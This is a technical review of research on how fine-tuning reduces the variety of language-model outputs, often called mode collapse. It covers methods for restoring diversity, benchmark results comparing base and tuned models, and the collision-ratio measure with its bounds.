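The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the reference policy's preference, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum. For the two solution methods, whose probabilities under the reference policy have a ratio of 9 to 1, the rarer one needs a bonus of only 0.022 when β is 0.01.

In the test with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both almost equally often and still learned the format. The results were mixed when GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests. RLOO is the ordinary algorithm to which they added MARA:

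| Model | Training reward | Reward from another model | EAD (wording) | Embedding diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA lowered the training reward by about 1% but raised the score from a separate reward model. Wording became more varied, and the number of distinct answers rose, although the increase with reverse KL was within the margin of error. Embedding diversity didn't recover, possibly because MARA gives its bonus for improbable strings, which include familiar ideas in unusual words.

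### Controlling entropy separately

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty separate weights in a method called Soft Preference Learning. If η is the weight on entropy and β the weight on staying likely under the reference policy, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\eta}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\eta}\right)$$

Setting η equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With both at 0.1, a 60/40 preference between two equally likely answers becomes 98/2. Raising η to 0.2 gives 88/12, and raising it to 1 keeps the split at 60/40. The ratio η/β works like a temperature for whole answers. Raising it flattens the distribution but keeps answers in the same order of probability, which token-by-token temperature doesn't guarantee.

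In chat tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the method gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature of a DPO model. This held for all nine pairings of three diversity measures with three quality measures, which supports the idea that low weight on entropy causes part of the loss of diversity. Quality still fell at high settings, and Slocum and colleagues recommend a value between ordinary DPO and proportional representation.

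There was a similar trade-off in mathematics. With 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning did 10% better than ordinary DPO on the hardest grade-school problems. DPO was better on easy and medium problems, and settings that increased diversity lowered the success rate of a single attempt.

More entropy can also mean more errors. Suppose the training objective is a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, plus an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1. At the optimum, each correct answer is 22,000 times as likely as each wrong one. But if there are a million wrong answers for every correct one, the wrong answers together still have 98% of the probability. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that a general entropy bonus raised entropy without making correct answers more varied, and that it improved on GRPO only slightly and inconsistently. The paper's own method, which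 spreads probability evenly over correct answers only, increased diversity while errors remained rare.

### Training towards a chosen distribution

Developers can also choose a target distribution and train the model to match it, instead of adjusting a reward. Kruszewski and colleagues take the base model's distribution, remove the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in the same proportions. RLVR with a KL penalty approaches this same target as β goes to 0, so their method tests whether models lose variety while being trained toward it. They use a family of divergences that ranges from forward KL, which favors covering every correct answer, to reverse KL, which favors avoiding wrong ones.

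They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Settings near forward KL solved more theorems at least once in 256 attempts than any other method they compared, but were less reliable on single attempts, where settings near reverse KL had the highest success rate. The choice of divergence affected variety even though the target stayed the same, which supports their explanation.

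Other methods report smaller costs or none:

- *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* describes a penalty that applies only to changes in the distribution among correct answers. It preserved their entropy and gave better results on mathematics than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.
- *Beyond Mode Collapse* matches a distribution proportional to reward within each group of sampled answers. On hard optimization problems, its solution quality was 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. This is only indirect evidence of variety, because the score measures how good the solutions are.
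- *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards answers for differing from each other, but only if they pass a quality threshold. Among 100 requests for a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Average accuracy on general benchmarks rose by 10.3 percentage points. The varied answers come from prompts that assign the model different numbered roles, so part of the variety depends on changing the prompt.

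### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues change the prompt instead of the model. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. They reason that a model whose probability is concentrated returns its most typical response to any prompt, but that a typical response to this prompt is a varied list.

Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes with 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of those from direct requests. In a further test on poems at several training stages of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the base model's diversity was 45.4%. With direct requests, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at about 30%. Fine-tuning had therefore made many poems unlikely as a first response without removing the model's ability to write them.

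Much of the gain can come from the list alone. Human raters scored the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list accounts for nearly all of the improvement for jokes and almost none for stories. A model writing a list also has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, unlike a model answering separate requests.

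*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides more evidence that a model can describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. When models were asked to choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of separate calls returned the same one. For some tasks, the top option's score exceeded the others' by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about a thousand to one, so changing the sampling settings could hardly help.

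The success of verbalized sampling doesn't show that typicality bias caused the concentration, because the method could also work if the cause were majority amplification, uniform SFT examples or an early lead in training. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list of responses with probabilities can reproduce the reference distribution, but their proof assumes that the listed probabilities are accurate.

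The method needs no training, but generating a list takes more time and tokens than generating a single answer. The basic version also lowered quality, more so in smaller models such as GPT-4.1-mini. In larger models, asking for step-by-step thinking before the list, or spreading the list over several turns, produced higher quality than direct requests.

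## Whether the loss of variety is mode collapse

Asking for several answers at once can recover much of the variety that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost, so "mode collapse" may be too strong a name for what fine-tuning does. Researchers who use the term or object to it often make different comparisons. Some compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, some compare it with people, and others count the different useful answers a user can get from it. A model can look collapsed next to its base model even if it has improved in the number of different useful answers it gives.

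### From image generators to chatbots

A mode is a peak of a probability distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two competing neural networks, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that tries to tell these images from real ones. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the method, warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different inputs into the same image. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs calls this mode collapse. According to the tutorial, complete collapse was rare in practice, but partial collapse was common. For example, a generator might produce many images of the same dog from different angles.

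A GAN is meant to reproduce the variety of its training images, so we can check for mode collapse by comparing its outputs with them. A chat assistant has no such obvious standard, because its developers don't want it to write like its pretraining text and rarely say how varied its answers should be.

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an influential forum post, applied the term to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. It compared davinci, a base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on any other number. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, that the question had no single answer. It often gave a single token more than 99% of the probability.

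*Mysteries of mode collapse* argues that the loss of variety isn't just the effect of a lower temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the reply about bugs, and at 1.9 the reply became nonsense rather than a different sensible answer. The post also describes "attractors", endings the model returned to even after words in the middle of a reply were changed. In one case the last sentence was identical to the original. Branches of a generation tree never merge, but here many of them led to nearly the same ending.

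The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. Its author added a correction after learning that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* explains. That follow-up also tested text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF and did not show the preference for 97.

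The correction removed the main evidence that RLHF was to blame, but it didn't rule RLHF out. The highly rated samples may have come from models trained with RLHF, in which case SFT could have reproduced a pattern that RLHF had created. A commenter on the follow-up also objected to its reliance on token entropy. In a known example, an RLHF model ended every story with a wedding party. Such stories could be unpredictable from one token to the next while having essentially the same plot.

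### Random numbers, games and poems

A request for a random number has a known correct distribution, so we know how varied the answers should be. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, collected 1,500 answers from each of several versions of Llama 3.1 asked for random integers from 0 to 10. They compared the base model with Meta's Instruct version and three versions trained with the Tülu 3 recipe. The fine-tuned models' answers were roughly ten times further from a uniform distribution than the base model's, or more. Every model gave 7 more often than any other number, but the base model did so by a much smaller margin, while Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time.

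When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the fine-tuned ones used the numbers more evenly than the base model but avoided repeats. Their most common result was ten different numbers, which fair random draws would produce only about once in 650 attempts. The base model's most common result was three repeats, the same as for fair random draws.

West and Potts then had the models play rock paper scissors and a game of hide and seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always chose the best reply to its likeliest move. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses:

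| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| Base | −22 | −15 | 34 | 51 |
| Tülu, SFT | −25 | −21 | −18 | 6 |
| Tülu, DPO | −35 | −34 | −50 | −30 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −40 | −34 | −55 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −37 | −50 | −13 | −38 |

The base model did best in every column. The Tülu versions come from successive stages of one recipe, so comparing them shows that SFT and DPO each made the model more predictable. The larger increase came from DPO in rock paper scissors and from SFT in hide and seek.

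Whether these results count as collapse depends on the comparison. The fine-tuned models are clearly collapsed relative to both a uniform distribution and the base model. But people asked for a random number also favor 7 and avoid repeats, so some of this behavior would be accurate if the task were to imitate people. *Mysteries of mode collapse* tried to rule out this explanation with prompts about a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still strongly preferred one number.

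The study's last test was a poetry contest among the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu model. Each model contributed five four-line poems on each of four topics, and people compared them in pairs. A base-model poem won for originality on all four topics. If every poem had been equally likely to win, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 81. Poems from the fine-tuned models won for pleasantness on all four topics and for overall preference on three. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), so training on people's preferences could plausibly favor pleasant poems over original ones.

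The contest measured how unusual the best poem was, not how much a model's poems differ from each other. A model could do well on that measure even if it wrote the same highly original poem again and again.

### Similar answers from different models

For most creative requests, human answers are a more natural standard than a uniform distribution. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models and found that their answers were significantly less diverse overall than those of human writers. Larger models were often less diverse than smaller ones from the same family.

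In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured similarity between models as well as within them. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same sentence. If different models converge like this, a user can't recover the lost variety by asking several of them.

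In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted 50 answers from each model in two dimensions and saw two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question both the example and the measurements. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about 12 topics, and "time" produced some of the least varied answers. A language model then recorded what each answer compared time to:

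| Comparison | 15 newer models | Original answers from 43 models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The answers have one very common metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. This corrects the description of the answers but hardly weakens the claim that they are alike, since nine out of ten of the original answers used a river metaphor (an answer can contain several comparisons). Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They argue that the rare metaphors matter because a different prompt can make them more common, and they found that prompting did raise diversity.

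Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will score far higher even if their ideas have nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Hoche and colleagues likewise found that embeddings capture topic better than content.

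Some of the effect remains after this correction, because ordinary answer pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody has collected human answers to the same 100 requests, so the scores can't show whether models are more alike than people would be. Jiang and colleagues now state in their paper that the unrelated answers aren't a matched baseline. The scores also don't show that fine-tuning caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes.

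### When instructions no longer bring out other views

A narrow default does little harm if users can easily change it. For example, a recipe assistant can reasonably suggest meat by default, as long as it stops when a user says they are vegan. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the narrowing of the default "default collapse" and distinguish it from a loss of steerability, which is the model's ability to adopt another view when prompted.

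They tested both with questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that reflect opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested the copies on questions left out of training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with SFT and DPO, Llama-3.1 with SFT and RLHF, and Gemma-4 with SFT.

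With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every question, as intended. But as training continued, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. For example, a model would choose the collectivist action even when the prompt described individual autonomy as the principle to follow. This loss of instruction-following extended to topics that hadn't appeared in training, and with RLHF and DPO it was larger when the KL penalty was weaker.

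The failure was mostly in recognition, since the models that no longer followed instructions usually also couldn't tell Dierking and colleagues which of the two actions expressed a given value. Training Llama-3.1 further on these recognition questions raised both its recognition and its steerability from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed mostly the same. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so part of the recovery may come from practice with that kind of prompt. Still, the quick recovery suggests that the model hadn't lost the information.

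Of these results, this one best fits the term "collapse", because an ordinary instruction no longer brings back the missing answers. It is also the least typical of real training, because the training signal always favored one side, whereas a real assistant is trained for a mixture of aims, including following instructions. Steerability fell later in free-form answers than in multiple choice, and some models that always picked the trained option could still argue for the other one in their own words.

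Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in the default. The developer chooses a target mix of views, and training adds a penalty for departing from it. At the optimum, the share of each view s is

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p_{\text{RLHF}}$ is the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce, $q$ is the target, and α is between 0 and 1. If RLHF alone would produce a 98/2 split and the target is 50/50, α = 0.5 gives 87.5/12.5. The penalty changes only how often each view appears. Within a view, the answers keep the relative probabilities they would have had under ordinary RLHF.

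### Several answers in one

The reply about bugs has another interpretation. A model that says there is no one answer and explains what different people think gives the same reply every time, but that reply may include several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this explains much of the apparent loss of variety. They distinguish distributional pluralism, in which separate answers express different views, from Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several views.

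One study compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended questions from internet forums, with five answers to each. On the contested questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, and the answers became about 11 times as long. GPT-4 then classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model mostly presented both and did so consistently.

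To check whether useful content had been lost, Lake and colleagues asked GPT-4 how much of each base-model answer the chat model's answer covered, and how helpful the base-model answer was. Base-model answers with a lot of uncovered content were usually unhelpful. In one example, the uncovered content included a block of computer data unrelated to the question.

They also tried to get the chat model's answers out of the base model by prompting alone, giving it example answers and a summary of the target answer. For each forum question, the closest of five base-model answers overlapped with the chat model's answer by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.34 between two chat answers. This comparison favors the base model, because the summary gives away much of the content and the best of five answers is compared with an average. The result supports the view that fine-tuning selects from what a base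 model can already write, but it doesn't show how often the base model would write such answers without such a prompt.

The argument works well for questions of fact and opinion, where one long answer can cover what several short ones would have said. It doesn't extend to fiction, because one story can't take the place of ten different ones. It also assumes that a list of views is as good as an argument for one of them, but a reader who wants the best case for an unpopular position gets less from a balanced summary. Lake and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and warn that their results don't show that models treat diverse views well in high-stakes settings.

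### Variety among acceptable answers

A user who asks for fifty program ideas and throws away the broken ones cares how many different ones are left. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effective semantic diversity, the diversity among outputs that meet a standard of quality. They run programs to check their quality and compare their meaning, and rely on language models as judges for ordinary text.

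By this standard, preference-tuned models were more diverse than base models or models with only SFT, although their wording and sentence structure were less varied. They scored higher because more of their answers were good enough to count. The good answers hadn't become more different from each other.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 20% of a base model's answers are acceptable and that no two acceptable answers are ever alike. A fine-tuned model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time, but they are of only five kinds, all equally common. The expected number of different acceptable answers is then:

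| Attempts | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |

The fine-tuned model produces more variety than the base model in ten attempts but much less in a hundred. A study that reports results for only one number of attempts can therefore support either conclusion, depending on the number chosen.

The example also shows why these results don't conflict with Karouzos and colleagues' finding that correct answers become less varied. A model can have more correct answers in total while the average difference between them falls.

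Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, add that no single measure of difference suits every request. They divide requests into eight kinds:

| Request | What counts as a meaningful difference |
|---|---|
| A question with one right answer | Nothing |
| A question with many right answers | A different right answer |
| A random choice | A different option |
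| A problem with one solution | A different method |
| An open design problem | A different approach |
| An encyclopedia question | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A different plot, setting, tone or other creative element |
| Advice or opinion | A different view |

In a small study, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o answers were meaningfully different. Half of them saw a definition of meaningful difference for that kind of request and half used their own judgment, and the two groups' verdicts had a correlation of 0.90. Verdicts from language models given the definitions had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people who hadn't seen them, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary overlap. Embeddings did worst on questions with one right answer (0.43), where embedding distance reflects differences in wording that people ignore.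 The study had only 15 pairs for each kind of request and left out mathematics problems because the participants weren't trained to judge them.

Jain and colleagues also used the definitions to prompt for variety. They asked the model to change the creative elements when writing a story, and to try another method but keep the same answer when solving a mathematics problem. This increased variety where it was useful and left it low elsewhere. They conclude that the supposed trade-off between diversity and quality may come from measuring both in the same way for every task. If a diversity measure rewards different answers to a question with one right answer, higher diversity will necessarily mean lower quality.

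### The collision ratio

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if each study named a target distribution and measured the distance from it. Skobelev, Fithian and Han do this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $p$ over answers, it is

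$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by the target's:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model $q$ is as varied as the target $p$. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse by this definition, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion, meaning that the model is more varied than the target.

Suppose that people choose evenly among four answers and a model chooses them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time. The collision probability is 4 · 0.25² = 0.25 for people and 0.7² + 3 · 0.1² = 0.52 for the model, which is 2.08 times as high. The inverse of the collision probability is another effective number of answers, and it falls from 4 to 1.92. The exponential of the entropy, which gives common answers less weight, would be 2.56 for this model. Longer texts almost never match exactly, so the average similarity of two texts replaces the chance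 of a match.

The ratio R measures only variety. If people's answers were split 70/10/10/10 across four options and the model's were split 10/70/10/10, R would be exactly 1 even though the model's most common answer was one that only 10% of people gave.

Skobelev and colleagues use this measure to ask whether SFT has a built-in tendency towards collapse. Fitting a model to different random samples from the same target gives slightly different models. Let $\hat q$ be the distribution from one such fit, and let the bias $b$ be the average of $\hat q$ over many fits minus the target $p$. Then the expected gap is

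$$\mathbb{E}[C(\hat q)] - C(p) = \text{variance} + \|b\|^2 + 2\,p \cdot b$$

The variance is the sum of the variances of the individual probabilities across fits. It and the squared bias can never be negative, so they always push towards collapse. The last term can have either sign. It is negative when the model gives too little probability to the target's common answers. Three small cases show how each term works:

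| Target | Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Last term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | Always 70/10/10/10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | +0.27 |
| 70/10/10/10 | Always 25/25/25/25 | 0 | 0.27 | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 in half of the fits, 0/100 in the rest | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

In the third case, the fits are correct on average, but each model gives the same answer every time. In the first case, any error would have made the model less varied, because the target was uniform and no distribution is more varied than a uniform one.

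To see which terms dominate, Skobelev and colleagues created two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each, using samples of different sizes. Models that started from random weights were too varied when trained on the smallest samples and mostly too concentrated when trained on larger ones. So SFT on limited data can leave a model either too varied or too concentrated, although two of the three terms favor collapse.

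### Surveys and programs

The same researchers then fine-tuned four small models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen3.5, on people's answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a multiple-choice question. Their developers had already tuned these models to follow instructions, so they weren't base models in the sense used here.

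Before the extra training, three of the four models were collapsed relative to people on all three surveys, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had ratios close to 1. After about 3,000 examples, the ratios for all four models were within 10% of 1 on every survey, and they stayed there as the amount of data increased. But training on only a little data could increase collapse, as it did for Qwen3.5-2B, whose ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22 before coming back down.

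The results for code were less one-sided. The models wrote 32 Python programs for each of about 2,600 problems, and Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure with that of human solutions. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Gemma models less varied than people and both Qwen models more varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios closer to 1.

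Ratios below 1 are good evidence that instruction-tuned models aren't always collapsed, but they don't show that those models can solve a problem in more ways. The human programs had all passed the tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the extra variety may be different mistakes.

### Why preference tuning can still reduce variety

These results are consistent with the losses found after preference tuning, because the two kinds of training have different targets. SFT on human answers moves the model toward the distribution of those answers, so more data brings it closer to human variety. Preference tuning moves the model toward the tilted distribution from the previous section, which can be far more concentrated than people's answers. If people are split 60/40 and the optimum is 98/2, the collision ratio at the optimum is 1.85, and collecting more preferences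 of the same kind would only bring the model closer to that value.

SFT can also reduce variety when its examples are less varied than people are, which may have happened in the Think line of Olmo 3.

Skobelev and colleagues prove that a model close enough to its target must also have about the right variety:

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The KL divergence here is the model's log loss on the target's answers minus the lowest loss any model could have. The proof has three steps:

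1. A collision depends on a pair of answers, so compare the distribution of pairs from the target with the distribution of pairs from the model. The similarity of a pair is always between 0 and 1, so its average can't differ by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the distributions of pairs.
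3. Because the two answers in a pair are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers. The two factors cancel.

For the uniform target and the 70/10/10/10 model, the divergence is 0.43 nats and the bound is 0.66, while the actual gap is 0.27. The bound holds but is loose. It becomes useless at 1 nat, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. A survey answer is a single choice, so a well-trained model can easily stay below that limit. In a long text the divergence adds up over tokens, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token comes to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which is above the limit.

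The bound also limits the difference between the two collision probabilities, not their ratio. For creative writing, the ratio can be large even when the difference is tiny. Suppose two people's stories match once in a million pairs, and a model writes exactly as people do 99% of the time and tells one stock story the other 1%. Its divergence from the target is only about 0.01 nats, and the gap in collision probability is about 0.0001, but two of the model's stories match about 100 times as often as stories by two people.
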